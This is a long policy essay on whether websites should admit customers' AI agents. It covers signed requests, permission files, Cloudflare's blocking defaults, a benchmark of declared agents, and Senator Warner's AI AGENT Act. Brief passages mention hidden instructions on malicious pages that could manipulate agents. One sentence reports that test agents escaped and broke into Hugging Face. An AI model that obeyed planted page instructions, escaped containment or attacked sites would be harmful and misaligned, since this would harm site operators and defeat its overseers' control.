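On December 23, 2025, Italy's competition authority announced that it had fined Ryanair about €256 million. It found that Ryanair had a dominant position in scheduled flights to and from Italy, and had abused it from April 2023 until at least April 2025 by making it harder for travel agencies to sell its flights.

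The authority described a campaign that became more aggressive over time:

1. From April 2023, Ryanair introduced facial recognition checks for passengers who had booked through agencies.
2. At the end of 2023, it blocked agencies' bookings completely or intermittently, including by refusing payment methods and deleting accounts.
3. From early 2024, it pressed online agencies to sign partnership agreements and traditional agencies to use special accounts. The conditions restricted their ability to sell its flights together with other services.

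The authority was concerned about competition between sellers of travel. Agencies can combine one airline's outbound flight with another's return and a hotel. If the largest airline in the market withholds its flights, or supplies them only on restrictive terms, agencies have less to offer and travellers lose some of those combinations. The approval agreements didn't solve this problem, because the authority considered their conditions part of the abuse.

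In April 2025 Ryanair offered agencies a fuller technical integration. The authority accepted that this could allow effective competition if Ryanair implemented it properly. A dominant airline may therefore be able to require agencies to use a particular connection, as long as the connection lets them compete. It could then also set reasonable rules about passwords, contact details and excessive searching.

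Ryanair called the decision legally flawed and said it would appeal. It cited a January 2024 judgment in which a Milan appeal court found that its direct sales benefited consumers by keeping fares low. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because selling direct may save money that Ryanair passes on to passengers, while blocking an agency that wants to sell the same flight with a hotel can still leave some passengers with a worse choice. Weighing these effects requires evidence about prices, including whether agencies overcharge as Ryanair claims.

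The decision would be hard to apply to United. US competition law gives companies much more freedom to refuse to deal, and United has strong competitors nationally, though it carries most passengers at Newark. A rule against abuse of dominance also doesn't help people when a smaller airline blocks their agents.

Even in Italy, it is unclear how the authority's reasoning would apply to a passenger's own agent. An assistant that finds a Ryanair flight to Palermo and pairs it with a hotel does much of what a travel agency does, and blocking it deprives the traveller of a similar service. But the authority was protecting businesses that compete to sell travel. An assistant that uses the passenger's card and adds no mark-up doesn't sell her anything, so Ryanair could argue that it had blocked a customer's tool rather than a competitor.

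## Signed requests, permission files and default blocks

A website that wants to admit customers' own agents but block scraping bots must first tell them apart. Engineers have proposed signatures that identify the company behind an agent, and files that list what agents may do on a site. Both work only if developers cooperate, and neither shows that a real customer sent the agent. Whoever decides which signatures to trust could favour large companies.

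### How an agent signs a request

The leading proposal for signed requests is Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. It uses two matching keys: a private key that makes signatures, and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Suppose ChatGPT's agent visits a booking site for a diner:

1. OpenAI has already published its public key at a standard address on its own website. It keeps the private key secret.
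2. The agent signs its request for a page with the private key. The signature covers the name of the booking site, the address of the public key, and the signature's start and expiry times.
3. The booking site, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rule it has chosen for that address, such as admitting the agent, limiting its searches or blocking it.

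The signature still works when the agent moves to a different network address. OpenAI doesn't need a separate agreement or password for every site. Sites identify the agent by the web address where OpenAI publishes its keys, so they still recognise the agent if OpenAI replaces those keys.

Signatures can help a site block an agent as well as admit it. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't exclude Muse by name in its robots.txt file because Muse had no label of its own. If Muse had signed its requests, Amazon could easily have named it.

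The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has adopted Web Bot Auth as a working document but not yet as a standard. The working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, 2026, according to the guide *web-bot-auth*. Meunier and Major published the current draft on September 1.

Companies began using signed requests before the standard was finished. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was signing requests and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver pages for many websites, were checking signatures. Lumar still considered the system niche on the open web.

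The most basic signature covers the name of the site but not the particular page, so someone who obtained a copy could reuse it elsewhere on that site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. OpenAI's Operator also signed the page's path, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. But the draft doesn't require a signature to cover the contents of a form, which is where the date and party size usually go. A basic signature therefore wouldn't settle a dispute between a restaurant and a diner over how many seats her agent had requested.

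### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. If the public key is on OpenAI's website, the signature is good evidence that OpenAI's agent sent the request. If the key is on a domain registered yesterday, the signature is very little evidence of who sent it, and the domain's owner can always switch to another domain.

A signature also doesn't show that a customer asked for anything. A company could sign requests from a diner's assistant, but it could just as easily sign requests from a program that copies restaurant availability into the company's database. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent's identity, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved.

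A single signature can also cover millions of customers. If one ChatGPT user checks for a table 300 times an hour, a site operator who can tell only that OpenAI sent the requests has to allow them or limit everyone who uses ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare now offers sites a Hashed User ID, a code that lets them act against one account among the many using the same agent. The operator still doesn't learn who the user is, and someone with five accounts would presumably look like five people.

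The company that signs a request is sometimes not the one that built the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs other companies' agents, signs requests by default. A site might trust Amazon without trusting every developer who uses the service. In Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker propose that each request also name the company whose agent it is. A site's rule for that company would then apply whichever service the agent runs on.

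Other proposals try to verify that a customer has authorized the agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that agents send a token linking them to a person's existing account and state what they intend to do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Cloudflare had announced its own identity tool, cloudflare.pay, which lets a merchant confirm that an agent is acting for a customer. Such a token would distinguish a diner's assistant from a bot acting for no one, but it wouldn't exclude a reseller who takes orders from real customers before the tables can be booked.

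Signing is also voluntary, as Wang and colleagues point out, and Perplexity chose not to label Comet's agent. People who book by hand send unsigned requests too, so a site can't block all unsigned requests without turning these customers away. It still needs its older anti-bot defences to detect agents that hide what they are.

### Permission files

An honest agent also needs to know what a site allows. Robots.txt can tell a crawler which pages it may fetch, but it can't tell an agent to search freely and ask its user before booking. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json for rules of this kind. A restaurant booking site might include these:

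```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#book",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
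      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Book more than one table for the same mealtime."
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule lets an agent use the search form up to 30 times an hour. The second lets it press the booking button only after a person confirms. The agent's browser software can enforce both by checking the file before each click and refusing any action the site doesn't allow. The third rule is in ordinary language, so the AI model has to interpret it, which makes enforcement less reliable. A complete file also needs basic information, such as its version and author, and it can point agents to an integration if the site has one.

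At 30 searches an hour, an agent watching for a cancellation would find one about a minute after it appeared, on average. That is slower than the agent that Resy banned, but much faster than a person who checks once an hour. The published format, *agent permissions*, applies the limit to each running copy of an agent, so someone who ran ten copies could search 300 times an hour without any copy breaking the rule.

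The confirmation rule is close to one that would address United's worry about unintended purchases. Marro and colleagues give a similar example, in which a travel assistant may check seats but needs a person's approval to confirm or pay. But the site receives the same click whether or not anyone approved, so it has to trust the agent's developer.

Nothing forces an agent to obey the permission file. Marro and colleagues argue that leaving out enforcement keeps the file simple enough for small websites, which could then concentrate on blocking the agents that break the rules. They cite robots.txt, which the major search engines generally obey and data scrapers often ignore. Well-known companies would probably make their booking agents follow the file, since they want sites to keep admitting them, but people who run resale bots have no such reason to comply. A dishonest site could also put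 instructions in the file to manipulate an agent, so developers have to treat it as cautiously as any other web page.

The rules in this example apply to every agent that reads them. A student's home-made agent gets the same 30 searches as ChatGPT, without needing a contract or a place on a list of approved agents. The file is therefore considerably fairer to agents than private agreements, if enough platforms and developers adopt it.

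### Cloudflare's search, agent and training categories

Marro and colleagues expect their file to suit booking and shopping sites better than sites that live on advertising, which lose money when software reads a page instead of a person. Cloudflare has chosen a stricter rule for pages with advertisements. In July 2026 it began letting all its customers, including those who pay nothing, set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic:

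| Category | What the software does | Default since September 15, 2026 on new domains' pages with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Builds an index so that it can answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Visits a page for a person, usually while the person waits | Blocked |
| Training | Collects text to train AI models | Blocked |

According to Lee and Becker, an advertisement on a page signals that the site's owner meant a person to see it. They expect search crawlers to send visitors to the site, whereas agents and training crawlers may keep people away. Owners can change these settings.

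The default applies only to domains that join Cloudflare, so an established platform such as OpenTable wouldn't start blocking agents because of it. Booking pages often have no advertisements, so the default may not affect them either. It probably has more effect earlier, when an agent is looking for a restaurant. If a diner asks her agent to find a good ramen restaurant and book it, the default could block the agent from a new local food guide but still let it use the restaurant's own booking page.

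Cloudflare also changed what it means by a "Verified" bot. It used to admit verified bots by default, but now it admits them only if the site allows their category. Unverified bots remain blocked by default. A developer can therefore identify an agent honestly, pass Cloudflare's checks and still find the agent blocked from pages with ads.

Cloudflare's bot detection missed most of the browser agents that Wang and colleagues tested. If it hasn't improved much since, a block on agents will mostly stop those that identify themselves, while agents that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser get through. That would weaken the incentive Lee and Becker want to create, where being honest about what a bot does gets it more access.

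### Blocks that nobody intended

Some agents also fail on sites whose operators want them. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) describes a likely cause of Muse's trouble at Walmart. When the site shows a button to confirm that the visitor is human, the interruption can make the agent fail the check, and the site then ejects it.

Some users suspected that Cloudflare's September change had made things worse for Muse. Cloudflare said it had no specific data to share. The new default is unlikely to explain the failures at Walmart, because Walmart's website is not a new domain, but some other sites that users complained about may have changed their own settings.

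Users also reported problems at eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut and Adidas, and Neely mentions reports of new blocks at Amtrak, the US passenger railway. These reports don't show which blocks were intentional. eBay said it didn't ban every outside shopping agent and was targeting unauthorised uses such as scraping, but some users said it had suspended their accounts. Suspension is harsh if the user only wanted to buy something and a filter mistook her agent for a scraper.

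Accidental blocks reduce the value of a platform's approval. An agreement between Meta and Walmart doesn't help a Muse user if Walmart's security software still blocks Muse. A signed request could fix this fairly easily by letting the software recognise Muse and skip the human check. Without a reliable way to recognise agents, sites may add more checks for everyone, which Neely expects to make the web more annoying for people who browse by hand.

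### The standard begun by Meta and Walmart

On October 6, 2026, a group of companies including Meta, Walmart, Stripe and Sierra announced that they were working on an open standard for how personal agents and businesses deal with each other. Sierra makes AI agents for customer service, and its co-founder Bret Taylor leads the effort. He says businesses that adopt it will be able to distinguish automated visitors from human ones and follow an agent's activity on their websites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*.

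PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) also lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket and Shopify as members. 24matins adds NiCE and Decagon. The group includes Meta and Instinct, which make personal agents, and Walmart, which sells to their users. But none of the named members is a restaurant platform, ticket seller or airline, so the standard may suit shopping and customer service better than allocating scarce slots.

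OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't joined when the group announced its plans, although Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board. If they support a different standard, a small booking site may have to build for both or choose one company's customers over another's. There are some signs of cooperation. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that competing AI companies were working on common protocols for agents. Rijo also describes a new coalition that is taking proposals on agent identity to the IETF, though its members remain unnamed.

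An open standard lets anyone build an agent that works with a shop's software, but it doesn't require the shop to accept that agent. Walmart could follow the standard exactly and still accept only Muse.

### Do sites treat declared agents differently?

*Get In, Decide, Prove*, an October 2026 benchmark by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, measured whether businesses' websites admit agents that identify themselves, and whether the pages then contain enough information for an agent to decide. The researchers, who work at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, used three kinds of visitor: a simple program that fetched pages, a full browser running without a visible window, and an ordinary browser on a person's own computer, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step. The first two gave their names and never tried to get past a barrier.

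In the most detailed part of the study, the researchers gave the agent one task at each of four large businesses. Each task named a product or room, set a maximum total price and required certain refund or cancellation terms. The researchers then counted how many of seven facts the agent could establish from each site, such as the total cost and whether the item was available.

| Business | Declared agent | Ordinary browser with a person present |
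|---|---|---|
| Airline | Blocked, 0 of 7 facts | 6 of 7 |
| Resort | Blocked, 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Hotel | Blocked at the offer pages, 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Subscription service | 3 of 7 with the full browser, 0 of 7 with the simple program | Not tested |

Three of the four businesses refused agents that identified themselves and let in a browser that looked like any other customer's. The study doesn't show that the agents were refused because they identified themselves, since the successful browser also ran on a person's own computer with that person present. The researchers didn't test an otherwise identical agent that didn't identify itself, and the sites might have blocked that one too.

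A larger test suggests that such refusals are less common elsewhere. The researchers sent both declared visitors to the home pages of 555 businesses that two payment companies had named as clients. At 105 of them (19%), neither visitor could read the page. This happened at 15 of 35 travel sites (43%), 29% of retail sites, and about 8% each of hotel sites and of sports and venue sites. These figures include timeouts and other errors as well as deliberate refusals, and they do not cover the later pages where bookings take place.

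The researchers scored each site by dividing the weight of the tests it passed by the weight of all the tests they could decide. This can give a blocked site a misleadingly high score. The hotel and the subscription service both scored 50 out of 100 with a declared agent. But the researchers could decide only 15% of the tests at the hotel, so its true score could have been between 7.5 and 92.5. They could decide 90% at the subscription service, so its true score could have been between 45 and 55.

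Access alone often wasn't enough. None of the four sites gave the agent enough information to confirm that an offer met its user's conditions. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page but described part of the fare as nonrefundable on another. The resort gave a nightly rate without saying whether tax was extra. In a separate test of 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, the simple program could work out the full price at only 18. It failed at 178, usually because the page didn't list the tax, and the rest were unreadable or unclear.

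Some of these failures come from the test's own rules. When an AI model checked a sample of the judgments about prices and terms, it agreed with 62% of them, and most of the errors made the merchants look worse than they were. But missing prices are still a problem for an agent with a strict budget. Someone booking by hand can see the total on the payment page, while a cautious agent may have to stop before then. An integration could give an approved agent the full price at the start.

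The declared visitors in this study had no signatures and weren't on any security company's list. The researchers suggest repeating the test with signed requests to see how much of the difference disappears, which would help developers decide whether signing is worth the effort.

### Who decides which agents to trust

The best argument for signed requests is that they let a site admit agents selectively. A site that can't recognise any agent must either admit everything or block everything it detects. With signatures, it can admit agents that have behaved well and remove any that start to abuse their access.

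Signatures could also help small developers. Getting an agent into OpenTable now takes a contract, which a student or a two-person company is unlikely to get. Web Bot Auth requires no prior relationship between the agent and the site, and Cloudflare offers free software for signing requests. A small developer could sign its agent's requests from the first day and build a reputation with every site the agent visits.

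Most sites won't study thousands of signatures. Suppose a restaurant group gets valid signed requests from OpenAI, which it recognises, and from a developer with 500 users, which it has never heard of. It will probably admit OpenAI and use its security provider's list to decide on the rest, so the small developer's access depends on whoever keeps that list.

Cloudflare has unusual power over which bots can reach websites. Lee and Becker say that more than 20% of web domains use its network, and they describe the loss of trusted status across all of them as "a deterrent with teeth". A developer that Cloudflare wrongly rejects could lose access to a large part of the web at once, which is much worse than a refusal from one restaurant platform. Cloudflare also co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, runs a list of verified bots, sets default blocks and sells tools to both websites and agents, though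 none of this proves that it favours large companies.

Cloudflare has answered part of this concern. It says it is making verification more open, and that developers need only show that they represent their bots honestly and don't abuse their access. It has also proposed a common format for lists of agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that a site can use several lists at once, so a consumer group or a university could publish its own. This would help sites that choose their own lists, but many will keep the default, and a competing list has little effect if few sites use it.

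*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) argues that if every request names its sender, it becomes trivially easy for sites to discriminate against individual bots. It proposes that a developer instead register with an independent organisation that publishes its conditions, such as proof that the developer is a real company or payment of $100. The agent can then prove to a website that it meets those conditions without revealing which agent it is. A site that accepts the organisation's credentials would have to admit a small developer's agent along with OpenAI's, since their credentials look the same.

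This would stop a site from using the credential to favour some agents over others that meet the same conditions. Rescorla and Barnes also describe its drawbacks. The site can limit how often each credential is used, but it can't use the credential to ban a particular agent or review that agent's past activity. It can still refuse everyone registered with a particular organisation, and an organisation with expensive conditions would exclude small developers just as a private list could. If registration is cheap, one operator can collect many credentials, much as the ticket brokers allegedly collected accounts.

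Scarce tables and tickets need a limit per person, because a limit per agent is easy to evade. Private Access Control Tokens, a system Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, comes closer to this. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes how a site that already knows a customer from her logins or purchases can vouch for her with an anonymous token, which her agent can present to other sites. If booking sites accepted these tokens from any agent, a customer could use a small developer's agent without waiting for someone to approve the developer.

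The tokens could also disadvantage people whom no large website knows well. Lee and Becker concede a similar problem with their own proposals, which may not extend trust "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable". A teenager buying her first concert ticket, or someone who avoids online accounts for privacy, might face more checks than a regular Shopify customer, whichever agent they use.

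Competition may discourage platforms from abusing their lists. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend*, warns businesses that a blocked agent will send its user to a competitor. Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in businesses admitting agents, but the point is reasonable for a shop selling kettles. It is much weaker for a restaurant whose tables are fully booked 90 seconds after reservations open, because other diners will take every table the blocked agents would have booked.

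## Proposals for a right to use one's own agent

A booking site can use a signature to identify whose agent is visiting, but the site still decides whether to let the agent in. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would limit that choice. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to use it through an agent. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make much the same idea a legal right on the largest US platforms. Both proposals suit ordinary shopping better than scarce bookings, because neither clearly settles what should happen when one customer's agent takes a table that another customer wanted.

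### Delegation

Pattison and colleagues defend three principles, the first of which is delegation. If a user is entitled to a service, she should be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent. The agent needs no permission of its own because it acts only on hers. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that refuses to listen to the relative is in effect refusing to listen to the patient.

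One objection is that platforms already stop customers from delegating to other people. For example, a news site can forbid subscribers to lend a friend their password. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend would otherwise have to pay for access, but an AI agent gets no private benefit from the article and would never have bought a subscription, so the site hasn't lost a customer.

This is true of the software but less clearly true of the company that runs it. Meta charges for some versions of Muse and could learn a lot about what its users buy. But companies that make browsers also earn money from them, and few people think that entitles a shop to block a browser. A better reason to object would be that the agent's maker was taking something for itself, such as a copy of every restaurant's availability. The delegation principle doesn't protect that, since no diner asked for it. Pattison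 and colleagues rely here on agency law, the old body of rules about people who act for others. Under those rules, an agent who goes beyond their instructions has done wrong.

Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser. In their view, a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a customer chooses, and an agent is just another way of using the site. The Ninth Circuit later called Perplexity's Assistant a tool as well, though only under anti-hacking law. The comparison fits best when the user supervises the agent, because an agent, unlike a browser, can keep looking for a table while its owner is asleep. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can work in a "superhuman way", and their principle covers an agent only while it keeps to limits that would also bind its user.

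### Transparency

Under the second principle, platforms should disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. When a site allows anonymous visitors, an agent could show that someone had authorised it without naming that person.

A customer whose agent keeps failing can't tell whether the agent is bad or the site is blocking it. If she knew, she could switch agents or use another site. Another site is little help when the restaurant she wants takes bookings only through Resy, but she could at least stop paying for an agent that Resy blocks.

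A law that required agents to identify themselves, but gave platforms no duty to admit them, could make agents easier to block and leave their users worse off. In the October test of agents that identified themselves, an airline, a resort and a hotel all refused them.

Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already act against some secret blocking. A platform may be misleading customers about something that affects what they buy if it offers them full access while quietly slowing down their agents. This remedy would be much narrower than a right of access, because a platform could comply by announcing that it blocks every agent.

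### When a platform may block an agent

Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The evidence can be a past incident or a safety test that shows a credible way for such agents to cause harm, so the platform doesn't have to wait for the damage. The restriction must then pass a test that courts in many countries use to judge limits on rights:

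1. It must actually help to achieve its stated aim.
2. No less restrictive rule would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

United's ban on booking by agents probably passes the first part but fails the second, because asking the passenger to confirm each purchase would prevent most of the same mistakes. A ban covering only the baggage declaration would be much more likely to pass.

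| Grounds that Pattison and colleagues accept | Grounds that they reject or doubt |
|---|---|
| Server load and infrastructure costs | Keeping customers' data locked in |
| Fraud and abuse | Protecting the platform's competitive position |
| Safety, such as agents buying controlled substances | Speculation about what might go wrong |
| Other people's privacy | Protecting advertising revenue, which they think "may" be illegitimate |
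| Conduct that would be illegal if the user did it herself | |
| Keeping some spaces for people, such as support groups, in exceptional cases | |

A platform can easily claim that a rule protecting its own assistant is a security measure. The second part of the test is the main safeguard against this, because it requires the platform to explain why a narrower security rule wouldn't work. But at present the platform usually judges that explanation itself.

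### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026. The bill would give each user of a large online platform the right to appoint one or more agents to act for them there "on the same terms as a user". Warner's office warned in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that dominant platforms could restrict competing agents or steer users towards their own products.

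A large platform, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, would have to maintain an interface that outside agents can use on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it connects its own agent, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent connection. Amazon could still promote Alexa, for example, but it couldn't let Alexa complete purchases while giving other agents only a product list.

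The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC first. Someone who runs an agent only for herself would count as a provider, so a student's home-made agent could qualify. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and it could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. No such body could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, though the draft would allow one funded by five large AI companies.

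Registered agents would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. They couldn't benefit themselves at the user's expense, use her data for advertising, or hand her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. They would also have to keep records of what they did. Users couldn't waive these duties, so a provider couldn't remove them in its terms of service.

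A platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication, and block an agent that failed them. The provider would get an explanation and a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC. The draft sets no deadline for deciding the appeal, so an agent might stay blocked for the whole Christmas season before its provider won.

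Platforms could also set thresholds for how often agents make requests, and charge fees or impose limits on agents that exceed them. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The FTC would enforce the act and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

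### Which bookings the bill would cover

The bill would do less for booking agents than its general language suggests, because it covers only large businesses. Amazon is almost certainly large enough, but a single restaurant isn't. OpenTable is hard to classify. It seats 1.9 billion diners a year, or about 158 million a month, but that figure is worldwide and probably counts the same people many times, and the draft doesn't define "customer."

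The bill would probably not cover airlines, even though Warner's office names travel booking as one of its uses. The draft gives the FTC the jurisdiction it already has under the FTC Act, which excludes airlines. It lifts the Act's limits for non-profit organisations and communications carriers but not for airlines. The FTC could therefore enforce the bill against a large enough online travel agency but not against United, whose ban on agents could stay in place. Adding the Department of Transportation as an enforcer would be a simple way to close this gap.

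The bill may not protect browser agents either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't address agents that operate the user's browser, and instead gives agents a separate "door". A platform could provide that and still block agents from its ordinary web page. This would make agents easier to identify and control, but their users would depend on the platform to offer them the same tables and prices as on the web page. The words "on the same terms as a user" should require that, though the FTC would have to check.

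### Status and reactions

Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, part of a wider package announced in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee doesn't seem to have acted on it by early December 2026. Both chambers are very unlikely to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January. If they don't, it will lapse and Warner would have to introduce it again.

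The proposal had little organised support at first. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists endorsements only for three other bills in the package, on data centres, retraining and doctoral education. A Republican objection also blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

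The law professor Ellen Goodman is sympathetic to the aim of letting people use their own agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares it to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which made telephone companies let customers attach their own equipment to the network. Unlike a telephone, however, an agent chooses what to buy, and Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. If an agent picks a more expensive restaurant, it may have misjudged its user's taste or favoured a partner of the company that made it, and it could be hard to tell which.

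She also worries that a government could misuse the registry against an AI company it disliked, although the registry would take some power over agents away from platforms and security companies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies, which makes the FTC more political.

The bill also leaves open whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* warns that agents can make absurd purchases that no user would knowingly approve. Platforms will be more willing to admit agents if they know they won't have to pay for such errors.

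### Britain and the European Union

British regulators have so far written mostly about protecting consumers from harmful agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published research and guidance on March 9, 2026. According to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, the CMA considers that consumer law covers the actions of a business's AI agent just as it covers those of its staff. This would help a diner if a restaurant's agent misled her about a cancellation fee, but it wouldn't give her own agent access to the restaurant's booking system.

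The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) also announces a joint statement of October 30 by members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, on protecting people and businesses in an "agentic" economy. Greenberg Traurig advises companies whose platforms host third-party agents to check their access terms and rankings for signs that they favour their own services, since these might attract scrutiny under competition law.

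Regulators in Britain and the EU have explained how existing laws may apply to agents (Reed Smith, 2026). The EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes designated "gatekeepers" open some services to competitors, comes closest to Warner's approach. Goodman notes that its rules have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta. They also deal mainly with operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging. No British or EU competition authority seems to have declared a general right for customers to use their own agents, though the Italian decision against Ryanair shows that a dominant airline can't always choose who sells its flights.

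### Ownership and the duty to deal

Platforms have a serious case against such a right. Resy built its booking system, signed up the restaurants and pays for the servers. A law that opened the system to every registered agent would let other companies build businesses on that investment. One of them might use the tables listed on Resy to attract millions of diners, then invite the restaurants to leave Resy and list with it instead.

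US competition law generally supports this objection. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that bought telephone service from one of Verizon's competitors complained that Verizon had failed to share its network properly. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share, but the Supreme Court held that failing to do so didn't also violate antitrust law. The Court feared that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing and leave judges to set prices and terms. *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a case about ski resorts, marks the limit of what a plaintiff can still win. Pattison and colleagues concede that *Trinko* makes an antitrust case for agent access unpromising.

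They answer that they want to change the law. That resolves the narrow legal point, since Congress created Verizon's duty to share and could create another, but the Court's practical concerns remain. Under Warner's bill, the FTC would have to decide what fee is fair and whether a change to an interface unreasonably harms agents. The 50-million threshold at least limits this work to a few companies, which have less reason than a start-up to stop investing because someone else's agent can use their site.

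Pattison and colleagues also argue that ownership has never given websites full control over how people use them. The law lets visitors use ad blockers and screen readers, which read pages aloud. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral marketplaces when someone wants to hold them liable for what their users do, and can't fairly drop that neutrality when a user sends an agent. The neutrality argument works well against Amazon's marketplace, where many companies sell to the public, but is weaker against an airline, which sells its own seats and has never claimed to be neutral about them.

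### Server costs, advertising and fraud

Agents can also raise platforms' costs. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered a company to stop using software that generated only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Pattison and colleagues respond that most AI traffic comes from crawlers collecting training data, and their principles wouldn't protect those crawlers. At one point in 2025, the crawlers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users. That ratio has probably fallen since Muse became popular, but limiting requests or charging a fee would still address the cost without a ban.

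Lost advertising revenue is a harder problem because a fee for server time doesn't replace it. If agents read restaurant reviews for everyone, nobody sees the advertisements that pay for the site. Pattison and colleagues reply that users may already block advertisements, that large platforms have themselves taken readers from publishers, and that agents could make small payments for what they read. The last idea is promising, but those payments may be five years away, which is too late for a site that loses its income this year. Pattison and colleagues accept that a platform could restrict agents temporarily for this reason. Booking platforms have less to lose, since an agent that reserves a table still brings the restaurant a diner.

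The risk of fraud is platforms' best argument against such a right. A thief with stolen login details could present his software as the victim's agent, and a legitimate agent might follow instructions hidden on a malicious page. Opening a platform to more agents also gives attackers more ways in. On the day Warner introduced his bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

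Both proposals address security risks by requiring agents to identify themselves, letting users withdraw permissions, and letting platforms exclude dangerous agents. Warner's draft lets a platform block an agent while the agent's provider fixes a security fault, without having to win a dispute first. This approach is reasonable for agents that identify themselves. Criminals won't register, but they already access platforms without a right to do so.

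### When an agent takes someone else's table

None of these replies helps the person who loses a table to a faster agent. An agent can read an article for its user without stopping anyone else from reading it, but if it books the last table at seven, nobody else can have that table. A diner is entitled to try for the table, and under the delegation principle her agent may try for her, but her claim is no stronger than that of someone booking by hand.

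Defenders of agents can fairly say that some people could already book faster than others before agents. A nurse on a ward can't open Resy at exactly nine as someone at a desk can, and an agent would give her a chance she doesn't have now. An open rule is also better than private approval. In the earlier example of ten tables and 100 people, the open rule gave all 60 people with fast agents an equal chance, while private approval shut out two-thirds of them.

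But the remaining 40 people, who book by hand, get no table in either case. A right to use one's own agent removes the advantage of having an *approved* agent, but people with any agent still have an advantage over those without one. Giving all 100 people equally fast agents would return each person's odds to 10%, since the restaurant would still have ten tables. But if each agent checked every 12 seconds, Resy would receive 30,000 requests an hour.

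Pattison and colleagues don't list scarcity as a ground for restriction, but they should. They accept harm to third parties as a ground for protecting privacy, and losing any realistic chance of a table harms third parties too. Resellers' software has taken slots this way for years, and the Berlin experiment showed how much this harms people who apply directly.

### Speed limits and human-only releases

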